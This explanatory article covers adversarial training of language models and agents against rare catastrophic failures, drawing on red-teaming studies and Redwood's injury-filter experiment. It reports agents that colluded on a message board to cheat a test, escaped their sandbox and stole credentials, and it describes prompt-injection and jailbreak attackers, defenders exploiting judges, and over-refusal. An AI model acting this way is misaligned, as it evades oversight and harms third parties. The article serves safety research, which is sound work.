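# Adversarial training against high-stakes failures: how it works and where its guarantees stop

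## Why is ordinary training not enough when one failure is too many?

Adversarial training is a way to improve a machine-learning model's worst-case behavior by finding inputs on which the model fails and training it to behave well on them. Researchers first developed the method mainly for image classifiers, then applied it to language models and to agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps. It matters most for high-stakes failures, which are actions so harmful that even one occurrence in use is unacceptable.

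Researchers describe adversarial training as a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender is the model being trained. The attacker, or red-teamer, is a person or model that searches for inputs that make the defender fail. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another model, decides whether an output counts as a failure.

In ordinary training, which has no attacker, developers draw examples from a large pool, score the model's output on each, and adjust the model's parameters to improve the average score. In supervised learning, the score measures how far the output is from a known right answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces outputs, a judge or an automatic check scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. Both methods aim to improve average-case performance, which is how well the model does across typical inputs. A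 model with excellent average-case performance can still have terrible worst-case performance, which is how badly it does on the least favourable input.

### When a good average is enough

For many uses, average performance is the right target. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. A film recommender is one example. If tastes shift and its suggestions get worse, users watch a few films they don't enjoy, but the developers don't have to foresee the shift because they can fix the suggestions by retraining on the new data.

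Christiano also states the low-stakes goal formally. The model should end up within roughly ρk√T of what an aligned model, one that acts as intended throughout, would have achieved. Here ρ bounds how much difference any single decision can make, k is the number of decisions that pass before the model can learn from what has happened, and T is the total number of decisions. Over a million decisions √T is only a thousand, so the shortfall per decision approaches zero as decisions accumulate. Mathematicians can prove bounds of this kind for well-behaved (convex) loss functions, but for neural networks Christiano offers a heuristic argument instead. He also assumes throughout that the developers have a good objective to train on.

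All of this depends on ρk being small. If one decision can destroy everything of value, then ρ is as large as everything of value, and the bound permits losing it. Christiano's low-stakes setting therefore requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources before retraining changes their behaviour. Where that condition fails, the setting is high-stakes, and "it will learn from its mistakes" stops being a safety argument. (Low-stakes does not mean harmless, incidentally. Christiano points out that a society could still deteriorate through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands.)

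In July 2026, during internal tests of several models' hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had been using an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of an independent investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. By the time OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, they had obtained private data and credentials, which retraining could not undo.

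### The three ingredients

A Redwood Research team (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) made it possible to study the high-stakes case experimentally. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, they define the problem using a measure of ordinary performance, a notion of catastrophe, and a form of oversight that is practical for developers during training but not in deployment.

Measuring ordinary performance rules out a trivial solution. Ziegler's team tested their method on the task of filtering injuries out of machine-written stories, where a filter that rejects every sentence would never let an injury through but would be useless. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that the team wanted to know how much performance a developer gives up by avoiding catastrophes, since a safety method that reduces performance creates a strong incentive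 to cut corners.

A catastrophe is a particular kind of behaviour that must never occur in use, whatever the input. The term doesn't cover every mistake. Developers can tolerate many failures of quality, such as dull sentences.

The problem is hard because oversight is limited after training. Ziegler and colleagues assume that during training some process can safely recognise a catastrophe in any new example, but that it takes too much work to run on everything the model does afterwards. Human labellers might closely examine a few tens of thousands of outputs in training, but not hundreds of millions in deployment. If developers could check every output, they could block the bad ones, and the model's own reliability would matter much less. Because they can't, the model has to work unsupervised in deployment, relying on what it learned in training.

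That is a generous assumption about the judge, and finding more examples of a failure does not help if the judge cannot recognise them. Ziegler said in the same interview that overseeing systems whose work people cannot easily evaluate is a separate and unsolved half of the alignment problem, and that a model trained on a weak signal may learn to fool it. The Hugging Face incident looks partly like this kind of failure. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, and found that attempts to probe the test infrastructure had become more frequent during the run and that training had reinforced them. OpenAI says only that this "may have contributed". If it did, the behaviour was common enough to show up in training, but nothing marked it as bad.

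### Why rare failures survive training

Even with a perfect judge, ordinary training can leave a failure in place. Ziegler and colleagues give two reasons. Conditions in use may differ from those in training, because the world has changed or because somebody is trying to break the model. Or the conditions may be the same, but the failure was too improbable to come up during training.

If a failure occurs with probability *p* on each output, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* outputs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a million, the chance of seeing the failure in 100,000 training samples is about 10%, so roughly nine training runs in ten would contain no example of it. In 100 million uses, the expected number of failures is 100, and the chance of none is practically zero.

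A heavier penalty does not fix this. Suppose an RL system loses a million points for a catastrophe and one point for an ordinary error. The larger penalty would affect the true average over infinitely many outputs, but training uses only the outputs the model actually produced, so a penalty for an event that never occurred changes no parameters. In the one run out of ten where the event does occur, it will usually occur once, and the model gets one correction for that instance.

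Real models do not fail at one fixed rate across all inputs, and this turns out to matter. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability of a query as the share of sampled answers to that query which show some unwanted behaviour. Many queries have small but non-zero values. A request that a model refuses on nearly every attempt can still, with enough repetition, draw out usable instructions for making a dangerous chemical, so one refusal is weak evidence that the query is safe. The chance of at least one bad output across *n* queries, each asked once, is

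$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

where *pᵢ* is the elicitation probability of query *i*. Evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while deployed models process billions a day. A clean test can put an upper bound on the failure rate, though a small test gives a loose one.

Much of the risk often comes from the few queries that are most likely to elicit a failure. If one query in 100,000 elicits a catastrophe 10% of the time and the others never do, the overall rate is again one in a million, so random sampling will probably miss it. But an attacker who finds that query will see the failure after about ten tries, and can then produce as many examples as the developers need. The case for adversarial training therefore depends on whether a search can find the bad queries faster than ordinary use would.

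### From average loss to worst loss

Computer vision researchers put this idea into mathematical form for neural networks. They had discovered adversarial examples, which are images that a network classifies wrongly even though they look almost identical to ordinary ones. The network may classify a photograph correctly and then fail on a copy with changes no person can see. Good average performance on natural photographs gave no protection, because the altered copies hardly ever occur unless someone constructs them.

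Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started by writing down what they wanted a robust model to guarantee. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The pair (*x*, *y*) is an input with its correct label, say a photograph and the word "cat", drawn from the distribution 𝒟 of naturally occurring examples. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and 𝔼 denotes the average over draws. For the robust version they took a min-max form with a long history in robust optimisation, the mathematics of choices that must hold up in the worst case. It inserts an attacker before the loss is measured:

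$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here δ is a change to the input, and 𝒮 is the set of changes the attacker may make. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding, for each image, the permitted change that increases the loss most. The defender solves the outer minimization by choosing the parameters that give the lowest loss under those changes. Unlike an ordinary test score, a resulting loss close to zero means that essentially no permitted change fools the model, including changes nobody thought to try.

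The promise holds only if training finds the true inner maximum, which nobody can compute exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it. Their attack computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the loss, takes a small step that way, pulls the image back if it has left the permitted set, and repeats. They ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points on each of five test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that attacks of the same general type would not find anything much worse, but conceded that isolated worse points might exist. The trained networks were still far from perfect. Against the strongest attacks tested, accuracy was above 89% on handwritten digits and 46% on CIFAR10, a standard set of small colour photographs.

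The objective also takes the worst case around each image but then averages across images, so a model could score well overall and still be vulnerable near a few of them. This may be acceptable for an image classifier, but not when one failure is too many.

### Which inputs should count?

The robust objective depends on 𝒮, which is easy to write down for images. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change every pixel by up to a fixed small amount. This set has a simple shape, so a program can search it by taking small steps. A picture of a cat with invisible changes is still a picture of a cat, so the original label stays correct and no judge has to check it.

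Text has no step half the size of a word, and a tiny edit, such as deleting "not" from a medical instruction, can reverse its meaning. Ziegler and colleagues observe that many researchers who attack language models have kept to small edits, which they assume leave the right answer unchanged, or to tasks where a program can check the answer. Ziegler's team let its own attackers write anything, because a catastrophe is just as bad when the input that caused it resembles no natural example. But once 𝒮 contains every possible text, the inner maximum cannot be found in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different prompts of 100 pieces, and someone has to judge the output for each one tried.

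An agent's input is hard to define because it includes web pages, files and the results of the agent's own earlier actions. The input that finally causes a failure may take hours to develop and may depend on what the agent did along the way. In the Hugging Face incident, the input also included messages from other agents, and OpenAI reports that the agents began to influence one another's behaviour and reasoning. The test's designers had written none of those messages, so an attacker trying to find the failure in advance would first have had to anticipate the message board the agents used.

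### Malign and benign failures

If nobody can search every input, it helps to know which failures are most important to find. Christiano distinguishes failures by whether the model remains competent. In a benign failure, the model doesn't know how to handle a situation and performs badly, as when it misreads a photograph. It may act erratically, or an outsider may exploit the weakness. In a malign failure, the model still acts competently, but toward a goal that nobody intended.

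Benign failures can still be catastrophic, since a blunder at the controls of something dangerous can kill as many people as a plot. Christiano distinguishes them from malign failures by their direction. Blunders have no consistent direction, whereas a competent system pursuing the wrong goal pushes steadily against what people want and can work around obstacles. He thinks it is neither necessary nor possible to eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He is more hopeful about malign ones, because they need skill, and a model becomes skilled only at the kinds of activity it practised in training. A malign failure must therefore use mechanisms that already run during training, under conditions that happen to turn them to bad use, and an investigator can look for those mechanisms. He regards the argument as subtle and easy to get wrong, and he admits that the line between the two kinds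 blurs. For example, a system that guesses people's preferences slightly wrong has made a mistake, but if it then optimises hard for that guess, it applies all its competence to the wrong goal.

The Hugging Face intrusion falls mostly on the malign side, because confused agents could not have carried it out. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and willing to go to extreme lengths for what it called a rather narrow goal. That account gives no sign that they wanted anything beyond a test score, and to get it they used the skills the test was built to measure.

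## How does the training loop work, step by step?

When the defender is a language model, the attacker is usually one too. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, trace the idea to Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 used RL to train one language model to attack another, with a toxicity classifier as the judge. The defender in that work stayed fixed. Many newer methods train both models, so that each round of attacks goes after the weaknesses the defender has now. One round goes like this:

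1. Specify which parts of the input the attacker may change and what counts as a failure.
2. Have the attacker write attacks, and run the defender on them.
3. Have the judge score the defender's responses.
4. Discard attacks that break the rules or repeat earlier ones.
5. Update the defender on the remaining attacks, mixed with ordinary tasks.
6. Update the attacker as well, and attack the new defender.

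### Setting the rules

The attacker's permissions should match what a real adversary could do. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly for prompt injection, which means planting an instruction in material a model reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. This attacker may edit one tool response, such as a search result, or a few unimportant files, but not the file that holds the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text it will replace, and it gets a limited number of trial runs against the defender. Each episode also has a specific goal, such as making the defender send out simulated private data or delete a directory, so the judge has a definite outcome to check.

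Chat models need different rules because the whole message comes from the attacker. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) start each episode from a seed, a plain request that may be harmful or harmless. The attacker rewrites the seed without changing the underlying request. The judge then decides whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal.

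*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker much more freedom by letting it write an entire task for an agent, including the user's request, the tool descriptions and the data the tools return. The search can then find more kinds of failure, but an untrained model cannot reliably write a task whose parts fit together, so the team began with supervised training on about 10,000 adversarial tasks and as many ordinary ones.

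### Writing and checking attacks

Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, had this problem with a Llama model, so they used a copy with its refusals removed. But a model that doesn't refuse may still write weak attacks. Bullwinkel's team tested a Llama model of this kind as an attacker against GPT-4.1, and its single-message attacks succeeded on 14% of the harmful requests in a test set. A Qwen model of similar size, trained by RL to attack, succeeded on 72.5%.

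An attack can also develop over several messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues allow up to five and score each one separately, so the attacker gets credit for the message that worked. Wallace and colleagues let their attacker call the defender as a tool, so it can test a draft attack and revise it based on the defender's response. Only the final version counts in the training that follows.

For some tasks, a short program can act as the judge, for example by checking whether a secret PIN appears in the output. Most other tasks need a language model as the judge. Wang and colleagues use a single model to read the defender's whole run, including its tool calls, and decide whether it was safe and whether the legitimate work got done.

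Another check covers the attack itself. Wallace and colleagues use programs and language models to reject attacks that break the rules, and the attacker gets no reward for these. They also reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. Paulus and colleagues check that the rewritten prompt still makes the same request as the seed. If it doesn't, the attacker cannot win with it and the defender learns nothing from it.

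A filter that compares text can easily remove exact copies, but it will miss the same trick in new words. So researchers have tried to reward variety of strategy instead.

### What each side earns

The simplest rewards that fit this loop are

$$R_A = V(x)\,F(x,y), \qquad R_D = \big(1-F(x,y)\big)\,U(x,y).$$

Here *x* is the attack and *y* is what the defender does in response. *F* is 1 if a failure occurs and 0 otherwise, *V* is 1 if the attack obeyed the rules, and *U* is 1 if the defender completed the legitimate task. The attacker earns a point only if it causes a failure while obeying the rules, and the defender earns one only if it resists the attack and completes the task.

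Each model then maximises its expected reward minus a penalty. Paulus and colleagues write the two objectives in this form:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_A(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\rho_\phi\,\|\,\rho_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_D(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The attacker is ρ, with parameters φ, and the defender is π, with parameters θ. *D*ₖₗ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, normally the same model before this training. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

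For the defender, the penalty helps to preserve ordinary skills and does little to prevent unlearning a rare behaviour, since cutting a failure from 1 in 10,000 to zero adds only about 0.0001 to the divergence. The attacker has to make something rare common, which adds far more. At the optimum of the attacker's objective, the relative odds of each attack grow by a factor of *e*^(*R*/β). If a valid failure earns a reward of 1 and β is 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. Successful attacks that made up 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's attempts would then make up 69% of the attacker's output. If they started at one in a million, they would reach only about 2%, and at one in a billion they would stay practically absent. The penalty therefore limits the search as well as stabilising it. Paulus and colleagues accept this limit because the penalty keeps the attacks in readable language, and they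 don't aim to defend against gibberish that happens to work.

The factor *U* rules out the trivial solution of refusing everything, which is equivalent to an injury filter that rejects every sentence. Without *U*, a defender that did this would collect the maximum reward on every attack. RL would find this policy easily, because a safety-trained model already refuses often and the reward would not penalize it for refusing more. The result would be extreme over-refusal, where the model refuses legitimate requests as a side effect of safety training.

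In chat, a request is usually either harmful or harmless as a whole, so developers have to add harmless requests to the training mix. Bullwinkel and colleagues include them in each defender batch and score those answers for helpfulness. Liu and colleagues have the attacker rewrite harmless seeds to look suspicious, and the attacker wins if the defender refuses. Even so, when Liu's team removed the private reasoning that their models normally write before answering, a Llama model complied with only 53% of a set of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts, compared with 94% with the reasoning.

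An agent's harmful instruction is often embedded in a legitimate task, so the judge can score safety and usefulness on the same run. Wang and colleagues score the defender +1 or −1 on each and add the two. If the entire request is harmful, a safe refusal counts as useful. Under this sum, and under the product above, a needless refusal scores the same as a run that finishes the user's task but also follows the harmful instruction. That looks wrong for high-stakes failures, where a developer would want to give safety more weight.

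### One update, worked through

Several of these teams train with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an RL algorithm that compares several responses to the same input with one another. Suppose the defender produces eight responses to one attack. In six it succeeds, for a reward of 1, and in two it fails, for a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO gives each response an advantage, which is its distance from the mean in standard deviations:

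$$\frac{1-0.75}{0.433}=+0.58, \qquad \frac{0-0.75}{0.433}=-1.73$$

The update raises the probability of the words in the six good responses and lowers it for the words in the two failures, giving each failure three times the weight of each success. A clipping rule stops the update for a word once its probability has changed by more than a set fraction, which limits how much one batch can change the model.

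If seven responses succeed and one fails, the failure's advantage is −2.65, so GRPO penalizes a lone failure more strongly than a common one. But if all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the defender learns nothing from that attack.

Rare failures are a serious problem because a group with no failures gives the defender no training signal. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance that a group of eight samples contains one is 1 − 0.9999⁸, or about 0.08%, so only about one group in 1,250 provides a signal. If the attacker finds an input on which the same failure happens 10% of the time, 57% of groups contain one. The attacker therefore has to make failures frequent before RL can train them away. The signal also becomes rarer as training succeeds. Once the failure rate on an attack has dropped to 1%, only about 8% of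 groups contain a failure, and lowering the rate further takes either many more samples or a new attack.

In *CHASE*, Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained a defender on about 800 plain harmful requests, which it nearly always refused, and about 800 successful attacks, with which it nearly always complied. Both sets had this problem and gave almost no signal. RL still raised the refusal rate on the attacks from zero to 48%, but no further. They then sampled many responses to each attack with high randomness, kept the best refusal, and used supervised learning to train the model to produce it. If the model never refused an attack, another language model wrote the refusal. Supervised learning can use a single good example, whereas GRPO needs responses to the same prompt that earn different rewards.

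Wang and colleagues give more weight to tasks on which the defender's rewards vary. The weights apply to both models, so the attacker's updates also depend more on tasks from which the defender can learn. Weighting has no effect on a group whose advantages are all zero, because the weighted advantages are still zero.

The attacker can lose its training signal too. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when neither model had been trained in its role beforehand, the defender soon dominated, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. They therefore train the attacker alone first, and give it partial credit on a scale from 0 to 1 and a separate score for the quality of the prompt it wrote. Each score is normalised within its group before they are combined, because otherwise the score that varies most would outweigh the others.

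### Comparing the designs

The design that needs the least compute trains the defender on a fixed set of attacks. Liu and colleagues compared this with their own method, Self-RedTeam, in which the attacker keeps learning. Training on the fixed set made the defender nearly perfect on its own training data but less robust than Self-RedTeam on other attacks. On WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial prompts, attacks on the same 14-billion-parameter model succeeded 51% of the time after training on fixed attacks and 37% of the time after Self-RedTeam. Self-RedTeam took 44–48% longer to run until an extra supervised stage closed the gap.

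Paulus and colleagues tested an intermediate design in which the attacker keeps writing new prompts but never improves. Freezing the attacker raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 8.5% to 16.6%, but made little difference on HarmBench, another standard test set (5.1% against 4.7%). The benefit of a learning attacker therefore depends a good deal on which attacks the test includes.

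Researchers also disagree about whether the game should be zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss. A zero-sum game is attractive because of a theorem that the defender responds safely to every prompt at a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. Liu and colleagues assume that a plain refusal always earns the defender zero, so the defender can guarantee itself at least zero by refusing. If its reward on some prompt were negative, the attacker would switch to that prompt and push the total below zero, which contradicts the guarantee. So at equilibrium the defender's response to every prompt scores at least zero, which means it is safe by the judge's standard.

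The theorem is weaker than it sounds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that actual training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. "Safe" means only that the judge approves. If the defender samples its answers, the equilibrium bounds only the average reward on each prompt. On a prompt the attacker has no reason to choose, good answers could therefore outweigh an occasional terrible one, which is the case that matters for high-stakes failures.

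Paulus and colleagues object to zero-sum rewards because an attacker that wins whenever the defender does badly can win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a proper refusal nor a helpful answer. They instead reward the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The attacker then has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, which is the confusion they want to train away. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) keeps opposed rewards but adds a bonus for variety to the attacker's reward, so its game is not strictly zero-sum either.

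The same model can serve as both attacker and defender, as in Self-RedTeam. This saves memory, but Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks under the right prompt is necessarily unsafe as a defender. They also warn that training in one role can affect the other, for example by teaching the attacker to refuse. Separate models can also differ in size. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with one of 14 billion, the defender became more robust, though it also refused more harmless prompts.

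| Work | Parameters | Rewards | Order of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Shared | Zero-sum, plus terms for format and for keeping the seed's intent | Both roles together |
| Paulus and colleagues | Separate | Attacker wins if the defender mistakes harmful for harmless, or the reverse | Both models at every step |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Separate | Opposed on attacks; defender also earns helpfulness reward on harmless prompts | Alternating, ten steps each |
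| Wang and colleagues | Separate | Attacker earns minus the defender's average reward on each task | Both models from the same runs |
| Yu and colleagues | Separate | Opposed, plus an attacker bonus for variety | Attacker first, then defender |

These choices seem to matter a lot. Paulus and colleagues report an attack success rate of 8.5% on WildJailbreak for their defender, against 41.1% for Self-RedTeam on the same Qwen model, but the two methods differ in many ways. A version of their method that uses GRPO and ordinary scores, and so differs from Self-RedTeam mainly in its separate rewards and parameters, had a rate of 22.3%. This suggests that the game itself accounts for a large part of the gap, though not all of it. Technical details can matter just as much. Their full method generates training data from a running average of each model's recent parameters, and without that averaging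 the rate rose to 49.5%, worse than Self-RedTeam.

Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable for training two models against each other, while Bullwinkel's team got stable runs after training the attacker first and normalising its scores separately. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have fixed their version.

### When the attacker repeats one trick

RL makes whatever works more likely, so an attacker that finds one good trick tends to keep using it. Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, then sorted its attacks into 35 known tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3% of them. When the defender learned as well, no tactic exceeded 30%, because a trick stops earning reward once the defender can resist it.

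Wallace and colleagues found that an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even when the defender was learning. Their remedy is to train the attacker against many defenders that are robust to different attacks, so that no one trick works on all of them. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that beat one model often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker was adapting to each.

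Bullwinkel and colleagues tried a more direct fix by encouraging randomness in the attacker's choice of words. One version helped slightly but was hard to tune. Another kept the wording varied, but the attacker continued to use the same strategy. They concluded that a reward for diversity has to apply to strategies, because one strategy can be worded in many ways.

Yu and colleagues encourage varied attacks with a 120-cell grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles of attack. The attacker declares which cell each attack belongs to and earns a bonus for spreading the collection of successful attacks more evenly across the grid. An attack in the emptiest cell gets the full bonus, and one in a crowded cell may get nothing. Failed attacks get half the bonus, so the attacker still has some incentive to explore.

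Late in training, this attacker was using 88% of the cells, against 46% for MAGIC, an earlier method without the bonus. But it still concentrated most of its attacks in a few cells, so they were only slightly more evenly spread than MAGIC's. Shannon entropy, a measure of evenness, was 3.46 for the new attacker and 3.38 for MAGIC, equivalent to spreading attacks evenly over about 32 and 29 cells. The grid also contains only the harms and styles its designers listed, so filling it doesn't establish good coverage of the inputs that cause failures.

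The practical benefit was clearer when Yu and colleagues tested both attackers on four models that neither had trained against. Between training steps 150 and 300, MAGIC's average success rate fell from 44% to 14%, while the new attacker's rose from 63% to 68%.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can report a failure that did not happen, and the attacker will learn to cause such reports. Wallace and colleagues give an example in which the rules forbade emojis and other symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the characters as forbidden symbols. Training then rewards the attacker for a useless attack and penalizes the defender for answering a reasonable request.

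Attackers can also drift away from the harmful goal, because the defender answers harmless requests more readily. To counter this, Markasserithodi and colleagues multiply a score for getting past the defender by a score for how well the response serves the original request. An attack that gets a full answer to the wrong question therefore scores zero, whereas averaging the two would give it half the maximum score. The second score had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings on 100 examples, which is good agreement for a training signal but leaves room for individual mistakes.

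The opposite error, missing a failure, is worse because training then rewards the failure. In the GRPO example above, suppose the judge misses one of the two failures. The group appears to have seven successes, and the missed failure gets an advantage of +0.38, so the update makes it more likely. Nothing later in the loop corrects this unless the judge catches the same behaviour another time.

The defender may even learn to cause scoring errors, for example by switching languages. To guard against this, Bullwinkel and colleagues give an answer zero if the request is in English and more than 30% of the letters in the answer are not Latin. Yu and colleagues use a judge with a middle category, "controversial", which they count as harmful. This catches more real failures but also raises more false alarms.

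Language models score single answers inconsistently but are better at choosing between two, so Paulus and colleagues have their judge compare pairs. When they used individual scores instead, rewards during training looked better, but the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 14.1%. They take this as a sign that the models had learned to exploit the judge. Comparing pairs also has a weakness for high-stakes failures, because if both answers are catastrophic, the less catastrophic one still wins.

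Evaluating with a different judge can reveal whether a defender has learned only to score well with the judge used in training. Liu and colleagues compared a defender trained with the judge Qwen3Guard to one trained with WildGuard. The Qwen3Guard version did better on 8 of 11 safety measures, including some scored by WildGuard. This is decent evidence that the improvement doesn't come from a quirk of a single judge, but it reveals little about mistakes that all the judges share, a problem that Ziegler's team had excluded by assumption.

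### When the two models go in circles

The defender may learn to block a new attack and, in the process, forget how to block an old one. The attacker can then return to the old one, and both models keep changing without getting anywhere. Yu and colleagues measure this by storing the attacks that worked at an earlier time *t*₀ and replaying them at a later time *t*:

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

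ASR is the attack success rate, and the average is over the stored attacks. Here *F* measures forgetting and is not the failure indicator used earlier. If *F* is clearly above zero, the defender has become more vulnerable to attacks it has already been exposed to.

To fix this, they keep training on old attacks. For each stored attack, they count how often it has succeeded (*s*) and failed (*f*), and estimate its chance of success as (1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*). They shrink both counts by 10% each round because old results are weaker evidence about a defender that has since changed. To choose an attack to replay, the program draws a random success rate for each one from the range consistent with its record, then picks the attack with the highest draw. It replays successful attacks often and occasionally retests attacks with few recorded results.

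The program deletes an attack when its estimate falls below 0.45 and its counts add up to more than two. Yu and colleagues say this prevents one lucky refusal from removing a dangerous attack, but two refusals can be enough. If each replay counts as one trial, a new attack that fails in two successive rounds drops to an estimate of 0.38 and is deleted. This would happen 81% of the time to an attack that still worked 10% of the time. The collection therefore retains attacks that work often, but it can easily lose the rarely successful ones that matter most in high-stakes use.

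Training curves cannot show whether the models are improving or cycling through the same behaviors, since the attack success rate rises and falls in both cases. A better test is to run saved versions of each model against earlier and later versions of the other. Wallace and colleagues did this for their attacker and found that later versions were almost always better than earlier ones at beating every version of the defender. Yu and colleagues found that later defenders still resisted earlier attackers, which succeeded no more than 1.9% of the time.

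When Yu and colleagues paired each attacker with the defender from the same round, the attacker succeeded only 1.6–3.4% of the time. This could mean that the defender had become strong or that the attacker had become useless, but the 68% success rate on unfamiliar models makes the latter unlikely.

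## What happened when researchers first aimed for almost no failures?

In its 2022 injury-filtering experiment, Redwood Research aimed for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced a sentence in which somebody got hurt. People wrote most of the attacks, because the team had tried and failed to train a language model to do it. Contractors also judged whether stories contained an injury, because no program could do so reliably. The team fell well short of its aim and later published an unusually frank account of why.

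### The story filter

The system had two parts. A generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. A classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the probability that the new sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another, up to 100 times. The team trained only the classifier against attacks, so a failure meant that the classifier let through a sentence that introduced an injury.

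Ziegler and colleagues defined injury broadly, which caused problems later. An injury was anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, including illness and death. A sentence also counted if it only implied an injury or revealed that an earlier one was worse than it seemed.

The stories came from a large archive of fan fiction. Injuries are rare in ordinary text, so the team used simple rules to find more, such as looking for "sliced" near a word for a weapon and away from any word for food. Contractors labelled 166,210 training snippets, each a three-sentence prompt plus one further sentence, and marked about 10% as injurious. The team counted "Unsure" labels as injurious to make the classifier cautious. The baseline was a classifier trained on this data alone.

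Early on, the team mistakenly trained the generator on only the alphabetical beginning of the archive, which was full of stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy, and they never corrected this. Ziegler told Filan that the results on ordinary text might therefore cover only a particular kind of injury.

### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it contained an injury and the classifier put the probability below 5%. This produced 1,492 training snippets.

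For the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased the successful attacks, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. This was an easy way to get 12,514 more snippets, but labellers found an injury in only 21% of them, because paraphrasing often removed it.

In the third round, contractors edited existing injurious snippets using software that highlighted the words with the most effect on the score and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower it. The contractors produced 4,904 snippets this way, 62% of them injurious.

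Ziegler and colleagues then compared the baseline classifier with three others, each trained on data from one more round than the one before. They kept every training set at 166,210 snippets by removing ordinary ones, so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount. Adversarial snippets made up about 11% of the last classifier's training set.

### The threshold did most of the work

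The team wanted the strictest threshold that wouldn't noticeably spoil the stories. They asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, then chose the lowest threshold at which they could be confident that raters would prefer the filtered sentence at least 48% of the time, where 50% means no loss of quality. The thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so the system rejected a sentence if the classifier estimated the chance of an injury at roughly 1 in 500 or more.

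At that setting the classifiers rejected about a quarter of harmless text. In use they rejected 50–60% of the generator's proposals, because violent prompts took more draws before a proposal passed. Raters still preferred the filtered sentence 49.2–49.6% of the time. Ziegler suggested to Filan that this was partly because a story can continue in many acceptable ways, so discarding most of them does little harm to quality. He guessed that filters could not be as cautious on a task with fewer good answers.

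To measure reliability on ordinary text, the team collected 100,033 new snippets without selecting for violence. Labellers found injuries in 2,447 of them, or 2.4%.

| Classifier | Injuries missed, of 2,447 | Harmless text rejected | Estimated failure rate after filtering (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 0.0030% (0–0.0070%) |
| + manual attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 0.0049% (0–0.0100%) |
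| + paraphrases | 2 | 27.8% | 0.0034% (0–0.0080%) |
| + tool-assisted attacks | 2 | 24.5% | 0.0022% (0–0.0056%) |

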